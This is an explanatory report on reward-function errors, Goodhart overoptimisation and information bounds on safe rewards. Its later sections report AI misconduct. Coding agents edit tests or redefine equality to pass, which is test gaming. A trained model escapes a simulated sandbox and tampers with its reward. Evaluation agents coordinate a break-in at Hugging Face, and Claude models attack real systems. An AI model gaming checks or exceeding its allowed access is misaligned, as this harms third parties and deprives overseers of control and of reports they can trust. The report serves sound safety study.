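A reward function can do very well on tests and still lead an agent down either route. Suppose that one kind of outcome makes up a millionth of the data and that the function overrates it by 100 points. This adds only 0.000001 × 100 = 0.0001 points to the average error, which no developer would notice. But a policy that always produces this outcome is scored 100 points too high. A test set of 10,000 outcomes has a 1% chance of containing at least one example, and raising that chance to 95% would require about three million outcomes.

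A standard inequality relates the two averages. Write e(o) for the size of the error on outcome o and D(o) for the outcome's probability in the data. As before, ρ(o | π) is its probability under the policy. Then

average error under the policy = Σ ρ(o | π) × e(o) = Σ [ρ(o | π) / D(o)] × D(o) × e(o)

The term in square brackets is the density ratio. Replacing it everywhere by its largest value can only increase the sum, so

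average error under the policy ≤ (largest density ratio) × (average error on the data)

In the example, the policy makes the outcome a million times as likely, so the bound is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100. This rules nothing out, because the entire loss is 100 points. No proof from the same two numbers could give a smaller bound, because the loss in the example reaches this one. The bound is even looser with realistic data. If the reward function is also off by half a point on everything else, the average error is about 0.5 and the bound is about 500,000.

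Most tests of reward models count how often the model ranks two answers in the right order, not how large its errors are. Misranking the outcome above would therefore lower the model's accuracy by about 0.0001 percentage points if one comparison in a million involved it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that this kind of score treats every wrong ranking as equally harmful, although some are harmless or even help training. Weighting the mistakes by their likely harm usually made the score a better predictor of how well a language model would perform after training, but the correlation could still be weak.

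### Measurements of reward overoptimisation

Goodhart's law is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the team used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

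They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far the result had moved from the original model using d, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for a thousand answers and 10 for sixty thousand.

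The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, and two formulas fitted it well:

best-of-n: gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning formula, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

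Independent bell-shaped errors can't explain the fall, since under them a higher score always means a higher true value on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers moving outside the range the proxy had learned from. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then reward answers that are far too long. They also note that the experiment doesn't capture any gap between the gold model and what people want, and that their language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. The curves also show averages, so a very rare disaster would hardly affect them.

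*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes theoretical work in which the true reward can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the proxy. A proxy that overrates every option by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting on it never does harm.

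#### Recent results

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to select the best of up to 8,192 answers. The peak gold gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and this rule accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in each setting.

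They also prove a ceiling for a simplified model:

expected gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, K is the limit on KL divergence from the original model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the part of the ceiling that depends on data from 3.8σ to only 5.2σ. Letting K grow much beyond log(pM) brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation.

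This advice is useful for average quality, but the simplified model includes no catastrophes. It treats the true values of answers as independent draws from a bell curve, so an answer that nobody compared has the average expected value. A hidden class of terrible answers that the proxy scores highly would violate that assumption. For all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined more closely, the gold scores were skewed towards the bad side.

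Other recent experiments show that accuracy on a fixed test is a poor predictor of what happens under optimisation. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two language models that act as judges. They scored 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2 and were also within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. Each judge was then used to train the same language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model trained with the slightly more accurate judge collapsed on outside tests, while the other kept improving. The judge behind the collapse had more often picked the right answer for a wrong reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because of its bullet points. This happened in 36.7% of its correct verdicts on RewardBench 2, against 20.1% for the other judge. Two judges are too few to establish the cause, but a preference for bullet points is the kind of error that goes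 unnoticed until a policy starts to exploit it.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a similar reversal in creative writing. At every model size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with a gold judge more often than judges that answered directly. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the reasoning judges reached a lower peak on the gold judge's ratings. After the peak, these policies lost 130 rating points on average, compared with 60 for policies trained with the direct judges. In one case, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

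The judges that answered directly may not have led to better stories. The gold judge also answered directly and came from the same model family, and a different judge preferred their stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's best-rated point opened with the same line. The repetition is harmless, but it looks like a small case of edge instantiation, since an opening that suits one story was used in nearly all of them.

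### When the bound is useful

The density-ratio bound is informative when the policy cannot make any outcome much more common than it was in the data. Best-of-n sampling keeps the density ratio at or below n, because an answer can win only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of drawing it at least once is at most n times its chance in a single draw. If developers measure an average error of 0.0001 points on the original model's answers, the average error under best-of-16 is at most 0.0016 points. With n = 60,000, as in the 2022 experiment, the limit would be 6 points.

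Best-of-n sampling can make an outcome at most n times as likely as it was before, but reinforcement learning has no built-in cap. This may help explain why *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on the benchmark is a good guide to results with best-of-n sampling but is not sufficient for reinforcement learning. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence, but this limits only the average logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's new and original probabilities. Rare outcomes can still become many times more likely, and the penalty may not be enough if the reward has heavy-tailed errors.

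A small ratio at each step can compound into a large one over a long task. If an agent makes each choice at most 1.1 times as likely as the original policy would, it can make a sequence of 100 choices up to 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, times as likely. A bound for single answers therefore guarantees little about an agent that runs a power grid for a year.

The measured error must also be the size of the gap between the learned reward and the true reward, on outcomes drawn from the distribution that appears in the ratio. The measured error omits harm that reviewers can't see, no matter how small the ratio is.

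When the old policy chose at random with known probabilities, Bastani and colleagues favour an evaluation method that doesn't use a learned model. The method uses only recorded cases where the old policy made the choice that the new one would make, and gives more weight to choices the old policy was less likely to make. The density ratio matters here too, because if the old policy rarely made those choices, a few cases get enormous weights and the estimate is very noisy. If it never made them, the method has no cases to use.

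Developers can also bring the ratio back down by collecting new labels on the optimised policy's outputs. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new proxy each time, adds β × d × log k to the final gold score. They assume that α and β stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up. Collecting new labels works well for mistakes that people can tolerate, but a catastrophe has to happen before anyone can label it, unless a simulator produces it or a reviewer imagines it first.

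A large bound is not evidence of harm, because it also counts errors that never mislead the agent, such as overrating every outcome by the same amount. But when the ratio is large and nobody knows which errors matter, the remaining option is to make the reward function accurate on rare outcomes too. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would take an impractical amount of information about the true reward.

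## How much a safe reward function would have to specify

How much information it takes to avoid a catastrophe depends on what counts as one. Work on reinforcement learning usually compares an agent with the best that any policy could achieve. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues point out that this comparison doesn't show whether the agent helps or harms. An agent that cuts power grid outages by 30% when a perfect agent would cut them by 90% falls far short of the best case, but everyone is still better off. Some researchers also compare the agent with the worst case, which is the most damage an equally capable agent could do if it tried. But the usual worry is about damage as a by-product, which is normally much less bad. Cutting down a rainforest is catastrophic for the animals there, but they would fare far worse if people set out to torture them.

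### Baseline value and orthogonal value

The paper's own definition uses two other reference points. Baseline value, V∅, is the true reward that designers can expect if they never deploy the agent. On the grid, this is the value of carrying on under human management. An agent that falls below the baseline has done harm, though perhaps no more than breaking a vase. The second reference point, orthogonal value, provides a scale for the harm. Orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected true reward of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, the events follow a random process that is statistically independent of the true reward, and among all such processes it is the one with the shortest computer program. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

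V ≤ η × V⊥ + (1 − η) × V∅

An agent whose performance is 0.5-catastrophic has therefore lost at least half of the difference in value between the baseline and a world shaped without regard for people. V is an average over everything the designers are unsure of before they build the agent, including their own preferences, which they could spell out with enough time but haven't. The definition applies to a way of building agents, so one lucky run doesn't change whether that way counts as catastrophic.

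Marklund and colleagues expect the baseline to be higher than orthogonal value in realistic cases, because people have long arranged the world to suit themselves and continue to do so. People also evolved in this world, so they want things it already has, such as oxygen.

The paper calculates both values for a toy world, a grid of 48 by 48 squares that wraps around at the edges. One square is the most desirable and another the most detestable, and both could be anywhere. At each step the reward is close to 1 near the desirable square, close to −1 near the detestable one, and close to 0 elsewhere. Rewards count for 10% less with each step into the future. People have moved the current position to within about ten squares of the desirable one, and without an agent they have an 80% chance of moving it a square closer at each step. Staying at the starting position forever would be worth about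 4.1, and the expected progress adds about 3.7, so the baseline is about 7.8. Orthogonal value is exactly 0, because a path chosen without regard to the two squares is as likely to pass near one as near the other. Performance is 0.5-catastrophic if it is 3.9 or less.

A wrong position on a grid is not a catastrophe, so the paper turns to Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. Suppose the world has a billion cells, each holding one of 440 kinds of block, and people have spent years building a city they love. There is also a city they would hate, in which every building looks like a giant spider. A random process that fills every cell without regard to these preferences produces rubble, with neither parks nor spider buildings. The core of a Python program for this process takes only 12 characters. Marklund and his co-authors argue that no program this short could favour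 worlds with beautiful parks or spider buildings, because it would have to describe them. So orthogonal value here means losing the city, which is terrible but far from the worst case. This argument is informal and depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest program, though the paper treats such languages as pathological.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines catastrophe differently. It calls a learned value function η-catastrophic if the expected true value ends up at or below a level η as optimisation becomes unlimited, whatever form the optimisation takes. A full catastrophe means the worst state in the world. Marklund and colleagues object that such a scale has no reference point between the extremes.

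Cross and colleagues use their definition to prove a result about worlds with finitely many states, where people value each state between 0 and 1 and no state is perfect. If a test accepts every function with just one wrong value, it will accept some fully catastrophic function. In their example, two trains approach a junction with two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. A function that matches the first three values but gives the crash a 1 has only one wrong value, yet an agent that maximises it will crash the trains. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and one wrong value is still enough. If people regard some states as perfect, a catastrophic function must also undervalue each of those, so a test can allow more wrong values and still be safe.

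This proves that a catastrophic function can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. A result about typical functions has to average over the true rewards people might have.

### A lower bound on information

Such an average appears in the theorem Marklund and colleagues proved in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026). They treat the true reward as an unknown function with values between −1 and 1 and ask how many bits of information about it the learned reward must contain. They measure this with the mutual information I(r*; r̂), the amount that knowing one function reveals about the other. If designers convey their preferences in a message of fixed length, it must have at least this many bits, whether it consists of code, human comparisons or a written constitution.

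The theorem needs a safety threshold, and the paper derives a range for it from two ignorant agents. The first chooses its policy without knowing anything about the world or about what people want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there. The second knows the world perfectly but maximises a reward function unrelated to what people want, so it would rearrange the world into whatever scores highest on that function. The threshold, V†, can lie anywhere between two limits. The lower limit u, referred to below as the uninformed level, is the second agent's expected true reward plus half a standard deviation. The upper limit is the best expected true reward that an agent of the first kind can get.

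In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues criticise a yardstick they used in an early version of the March paper, an agent with an unrelated goal. Its validity depends on what such an agent would bring about, which is far from obvious. Dropping this yardstick affects what "catastrophe" means but hardly affects the theorem. Under the theorem's assumptions, every outcome chosen without regard to the true reward has the same expected value, so an agent with an unrelated goal does exactly as well as an orthogonal course of events.

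The other ingredient is attainability, the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring about a given outcome. Since designers don't know exactly what the world is like, the theorem averages this probability over the worlds they consider possible. An outcome is a complete course of events, so the average is usually tiny. If the grid company described a perfect year minute by minute, the weather alone would almost certainly prevent that exact year from happening.

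Now suppose an agent chooses the policy with the highest expected learned reward, and its expected true reward is at least V†. Then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ D(V† ‖ u) / α

where α is the highest average attainability of any outcome, and D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V† and u:

D(V† ‖ u) = V† × log₂(V† / u) + (1 − V†) × log₂((1 − V†) / (1 − u))

The proof assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes that the true reward is independent of what the agent can bring about. If the learned reward contains less information than the bound requires, a fully capable agent that maximises it will fall below the threshold on average.

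D grows with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome. Dividing D by α multiplies it by 1/α, which is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designers must identify before they can expect one to be attainable. Marklund and colleagues compare this list of outcomes to a contingency plan, in which each outcome is a fallback in case the earlier ones are impossible.

### The proof in a simple case

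Suppose every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. Each outcome has a 1% chance of being safe and a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, independently of everything else. Every policy leads to one outcome with certainty. 90% of policies lead to safe outcomes, so an agent picking a policy at random would usually do no harm. The agent knows which outcomes are attainable and picks the one with the highest learned reward. How much information must the learned reward contain for that outcome to be safe at least half the time?

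1. Sort all outcomes at random into a million groups, draw one group at random, and let its members be the attainable outcomes. Each outcome is then attainable with probability one in a million, just as before.
2. The designers fix the learned reward before the draw. In each group, one outcome scores highest, and the agent will pick the top outcome of whichever group comes up. Its chance of ending up safe is therefore the average, over all million groups, of the chance that the top outcome is safe.
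3. If the learned reward contains no information about the true reward, each top outcome is safe with probability 0.01. Raising this probability to p takes at least D(p ‖ 0.01) bits about that group. This follows from the data processing inequality, a standard result that no manipulation of a message can add information to it. For p = 0.5, the minimum is 2.33 bits.
4. No outcome belongs to two groups, and true rewards are independent, so information about one group is useless for the others. The requirements therefore add up.
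5. The designers might hope to save bits by getting some groups right and ignoring the rest. But D is a convex function, which makes an even spread the cheapest way to reach a given average. Making the top outcome certainly safe in about half the groups would cost 3.3 million bits, while making it safe with probability 0.5 in every group costs at least 1,000,000 × 2.33, or 2.33 million.

The factor of a million is there only because the designers don't know which group will come up. If they knew, the same argument would require just 2.33 bits.

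### From kilobytes to gigabytes

The bound of 2.33 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs take up on a phone. Changing the inputs gives very different amounts:

| Threshold V† | Uninformed level u | Highest attainability α | Minimum information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | one in a million | 290 kilobytes |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | one in a million | 690 kilobytes |
| 0.5 | one in a trillion | one in a million | 2.4 megabytes |
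| 0.5 | 0.01 | one in a trillion | 290 gigabytes |

Lowering attainability by a factor of a million raises the bound a millionfold, but lowering the uninformed level by a factor of ten billion raises it only eightfold, because D depends on the logarithm of that level.

The Skywork reward model discussed earlier was trained on 26 million comparisons. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so these comparisons contain at most 3.3 megabytes of information about what people want, and probably much less, since many of the choices were predictable. The maximum is enough for the first three rows of the table, but the last row requires about 90,000 times as much.

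Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for their coding agent. Specifying one outcome, with all its prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and a sufficient contingency plan might need to list millions or billions of outcomes. The total would then be millions or billions of terabytes, which no company could supply.

But the theorem counts the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe one in full. If one possible log in a trillion were safe, 40 bits would be enough to pick out a safe log, however long it was. Picking one out would take a terabyte only if safe logs made up less than one in 2^(8 trillion) of all possible logs. That could be true if "all possible logs" includes every string of characters, since nearly all of those are noise. The estimate therefore depends on what the designers count as a possible outcome,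 and on whether they need to rule out the noise one string at a time.

The theorem is proved, but the claim that safe reward functions need an impractical amount of information rests on informal estimates of two quantities. Attainability is the more important of the two unless safe outcomes are extremely rare, and the paper estimates it only as "perhaps millions or billions" of fallbacks.

### Outcomes that resemble one another

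True rewards are not independent in practice. If engineers dread a blackout on Monday, they probably dread one on Tuesday too. Marklund and colleagues cover an extreme form of this dependence in a second theorem, which divides outcomes into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The bound has the same form as before, except that α is now the highest average probability with which an informed agent could land anywhere in a single group.

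Grouping similar outcomes lowers the bound unless the members of each group are always either all attainable or all unattainable. Suppose each group contains a million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million. In the all-or-none case, theChance that a group contains an attainable outcome is still one in a million, and the bound is still 2.33 million bits. If each member is attainable independently of the others, there is a 63% chance that at least one is, and the bound drops to 3.7 bits.

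The paper argues that the first case is closer to the truth because, in a world without chance events, similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. If they are exactly equally attainable, grouping them does not change the bound. Equal attainability is plausible when one obstacle blocks a whole group. For instance, if no drug can cure a certain disease, the agent cannot reach any future that contains the cure. Equal attainability is less plausible when outcomes differ only in details that nobody cares about, such as the exact minute of each power cut. The weather may then rule out any particular version, but the agent can still reach at least one.

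Because the formula uses the highest attainability, a single group that the agent can reliably reach makes the bound small. Suppose one group contains all the years when the grid software stays as it is and outages continue at about the usual rate, and the agent can bring about such a year 90% of the time by doing nothing. The bound is then 2.6 bits. The theorem would no longer show that specifying a safe reward is hard, though it could still be hard, since the designers would have to describe this group without also including years when the agent recalibrates the sensors.

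The size of the groups in practice is an empirical question. A thousand reversed labels in one area of advice made the Skywork model prefer harmful answers in seven other areas, so the model treated a wide range of harms as a single group. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

### Agents and objectives outside the theorem

The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of what the agent can bring about. The match between lungs and oxygen gives us reason to doubt this, because outcomes that suit people are probably easier to reach in a world that produced them than in an arbitrary one. The formula doesn't cover this case, but it gives some idea of how much the assumption could matter. Raising the uninformed level from 0.01 to 0.4 cuts the first row of the table from 2.33 million bits to about 29,000. But a very capable agent would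 have options that never existed while human tastes were evolving, and there is much less reason to expect those to suit people.

#### Imperfect maximisers

The theorem's agent knows the world completely and finds the policy with the highest score, and current systems do neither. Developers usually stop training early and then deploy the system with fixed parameters, so it doesn't explicitly optimise any reward while in use. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and say that researchers still need to work out when such frozen systems are safe, since they may behave as if they were optimising something. The paper also proves that sufficiently limited optimisation of even a poorly informed reward can be beneficial.

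*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* is more hopeful about systems with imperfect motives. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, yet they can be reliable enough for practical use, even on images unlike their training data. Perhaps AI systems with strange motives could also behave well enough. But the essay calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to stop a smarter-than-human system from seeking control over people. An agent that searches widely for high scores may well find the cases where its reward is wrong, whereas an image classifier doesn't search for images it will misclassify.

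#### Objectives fixed in advance

In the simple case, almost all the bits were needed because the reward was fixed before anyone knew what was attainable. Designers who can update the objective during use might need far fewer, and Marklund and colleagues regard this as a promising direction. But back-and-forth communication also has limits. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) models alignment as a process in which rational agents communicate until they agree on a set of tasks. They can reach agreement with probability as close to 1 as desired, but the paper proves that when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large, no method of communicating can avoid exponential overhead. This is a problem for agreement on everything that might ever come up, but a company that needs to agree with its agent only about the situations the grid actually gets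 into may have a much shorter list to cover.

#### Scores for outcomes alone

The learned reward in the theorem can depend on what happens but not on what the agent does. Without this restriction, the learned reward in the simple case would need no information about the true reward. Because 90% of policies were safe, it could give the top score to one arbitrary policy, and the agent would be safe 90% of the time. Similarly, the grid company might find it easier to reward familiar ways of working than to describe every acceptable year.

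That may not be useful for ambitious tasks. In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024), Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen compare giving someone exact instructions for baking a cake with asking for a cake and letting them work out the steps. Nobody can write exact instructions for curing cancer, because the work will run into obstacles that nobody can predict. Designers can only describe the result, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. Barnett and Gillen conclude that a system able to do such work must be good at choosing actions for their results.

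They also describe constraints that apply directly to actions, such as "don't kill" or a rule to follow a certain procedure. A designer could combine these constraints with a goal stated as a result, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. The constraints might still have gaps like those in the list of forbidden drugs, so it is hard to say how much safety they would add.

### Whether pretrained models already know enough

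Designers don't have to supply all the information themselves. Developers build most reward models from language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of information about what people want. *AI is easy to control* (2023), by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, argues that human values are easy for AI systems to learn. Pope clarified in a comment on *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a critical response to the essay, that this meant values are also easy to internalise and to connect to decisions. On this view, developers should get an aligned system long before they get one that could destroy civilisation by itself. A summary of Pope's earlier *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* gives a related reason for optimism, that training on human text makes AI systems more like people.

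The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reaches a similar conclusion from the concept of intelligence. Mitchell (2019) dismissed worries about a "superintelligent — yet strangely mechanical" AI as science fiction. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* quotes her from a 2023 debate, in which she discussed an imaginary AI that is asked to fix climate change and decides to eliminate humans because they cause the carbon emissions. She called it a fallacy to think that a machine could be smarter than people in every respect and still not understand why they had made the request.

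This argument concerns machines that surpass people at everything, so it offers little reassurance about today's models. Mitchell herself warns in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that language models may appear to understand language without understanding it as people do. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts that AI will combine superhuman abilities in some areas with surprisingly poor ones in others. Such a system could be very good at grid software and still misjudge what the engineers would object to.

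#### Knowing and caring

The usual reply is that a capable system will know what people want but won't necessarily act on it. In *Quick takes*, Nate Soares says that nobody ever disputed that the system would know, and that the hard part is getting it to care. Soares compares this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants. People understood where children come from when they invented birth control, but they cared about other things, which had gone together with having children until circumstances changed. Pope rejects the analogy, arguing that machine learning and evolution differ in ways that produce different results.

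The reply matters even for a system whose only aim is a high score. The grid agent would loosen the thresholds even if it knew how much engineers dread blackouts. In the theorem's terms, the true reward must affect the learned scores, and what the agent knows doesn't count unless the scores reflect it.

Developers can try to bring that knowledge into the scores. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* accepts that understanding is different from wanting, but describes three ways to use a system's understanding. First, developers can train on human comparisons, using a limited number of judgements to select concepts that the language model already has. Second, they can state an agent's goals in ordinary language and rely on the model to interpret them. Third, they could find the network's internal representation of an idea such as human flourishing and wire the system to value it.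 The essay describes the likely result of such methods as only a loose initial alignment, and leaves open whether it would survive further learning.

All of these methods require developers to act while they can still change the system's goals. The 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage quoted in *Alignment is proven tractable*, warned against waiting until an AI is clever enough to understand what people mean, because by then it will resist changes to its goals. The essay on dumb superintelligence replies that neural networks have improved fairly predictably, so developers can pause training when the system understands a good deal about human values but is not yet dangerous.

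Steven Byrnes and Belrose also disagree about whether the optimistic argument depends on today's training methods. Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* argues that almost all of Pope and Belrose's essay would fail if developers trained future AI very differently. Belrose thinks the argument holds as long as developers can directly adjust the system's internals.

#### What pretraining adds to the count

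The theorem can't be used to predict whether systems will acquire good values before dangerous abilities, because its agent is fully capable from the start. But it does show when pretraining could supply enough information about the true reward. The Skywork model has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, so its scores can't contain more than 16 gigabytes of that information, whatever data it was trained on. That is about 55,000 times the 290 kilobytes in the first row of the table, but far less than the 290 gigabytes in the last. If attainability is around one in a trillion and the other assumptions hold, no reward model of this size is safe to maximise without limit.

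Pretraining also weakens one of those assumptions, that the learned reward contains no information about which world the agent is in beyond what the true reward reveals. Human writing describes the actual world, including much of what is possible in it. A reward model that has learned from this writing doesn't need a fallback for every world that designers can imagine, so it may need far fewer bits than the theorem suggests.

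If the smaller figures are right, a safe reward function would fit easily in the network, but it is unclear how much of what the network has learned affects its scores. The evidence so far is mixed. The Skywork model reliably scored sound advice above harmful advice, as Belrose and Pope would expect. But it also gave high scores to optimised gibberish, which the language model it was built from could presumably recognise as gibberish.

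## What has been observed in trained systems

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. People play it to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could keep turning in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

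The reward scored a failed boat race above a finished one, and the cause is certain because the agent trained on the game's own score. But nothing was at stake, and anyone watching could see that the boat wasn't racing. The researchers thought a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it. Other early cases are similar, and Marklund and colleagues, citing a catalogue of such cases and other earlier work, judge most of them benign. The overoptimisation curves for language models also show worse answers rather than damage.

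### Coding agents that cheat on tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often coding agents exploit the tests that grade them. It used tasks from two established benchmarks, with the tests altered to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The agents could read and edit the tests, but were instructed to leave them alone, put the specification first, and stop and explain if they found a flawed test. An agent could pass only by cheating, because no solution that followed the specification would satisfy the altered tests.

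GPT-5, the best performer of the eight models, cheated on 76% of the realistic multi-file tasks when one expected value was wrong, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming problems with one wrong value, it cheated 2.9% of the time. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the test inputs or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

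A score that counts passed tests rates a program as a success even if it cheats to pass faulty tests and doesn't do what the user asked. The harm in this experiment is minor, and the researchers deliberately put the faults in the tests. The experiment also can't identify a cause in training, because it tested finished models. On short problems with contradictory tests, changing a few sentences of instruction cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest one. On the multi-file tasks, letting it hand the problem to a person cut cheating from 54% to 9%, though this helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

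### Rewarding cheats on purpose

Testing whether rewarded cheating changes a model's behaviour elsewhere requires control over its training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a test. Anthropic gathered 80 of its training environments (tasks and the means of rewarding them) that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. It trained a model in its large Opus class on them, then placed the model in scenarios where another language model made up the result of every action.

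The model broke out of its simulated sandbox (an isolated computer environment) and attacked simulated outside companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building bioweapons if that would satisfy a grader. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity scenarios on an earlier version of the model, from before this training, and on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly.

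This comparison is good evidence that the training caused the change. The reward wrongly scored cheats as successes, which is the kind of error this report is about, but it presumably never scored an attack on another company, because the training tasks didn't involve one. The model generalised from cheating to attacking, which is closer to goal misgeneralisation. So a scoring error that does trivial damage in training can lead to serious damage in situations the reward never covered. A bound on the size of the error during training would not reveal this.

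Ordinary training contains fewer exploitable tasks than this experiment did, but it contains some. When Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of those in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Two months earlier, the company had noticed that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, was adding more and more disclaimers because a reward meant to encourage honesty favoured them. It discarded three days of training and changed the environments. In that case the reward clearly caused the problem, which did trivial harm and was easy to correct.

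### Break-ins during evaluations

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which is based on six days outside researchers spent at OpenAI.

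The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). They also downloaded four private code repositories and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI (The Next Web, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). This was a serious crime by human standards, though far from a catastrophe.

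Most of the agents had already found the right answer to their task by cheating. But they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, and METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the program checked only the answer, so an agent that submitted the right answer after breaking into another company scored the same as one that had stayed in its sandbox. The break-in was therefore a by-product of pursuing the score, like the blackout on the grid, except that the gain the agents expected did not exist.

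METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. A few declined to take part, and those that joined did so because they thought it would help the group cheat.

#### How far the training reward explains it

The evidence on how the behaviour arose in training comes from OpenAI's technical report, because METR's investigation did not cover this question. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task both became more common over the training runs behind the incident, and the probing also sometimes earned reward.

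OpenAI concludes only that this reinforcement "may have contributed" to the behaviour, which seems about right. The behaviour earned reward and became more common, as one would expect if the reward caused it, and Anthropic's experiment shows that such an effect is possible. But OpenAI has not described retraining the model without the faulty rewards to see whether the behaviour disappears.

The test conditions also mattered. The test included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents also ran without the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. In later tests, those instructions and software reduced attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

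#### Claude on real systems

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. In the case that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted records there.

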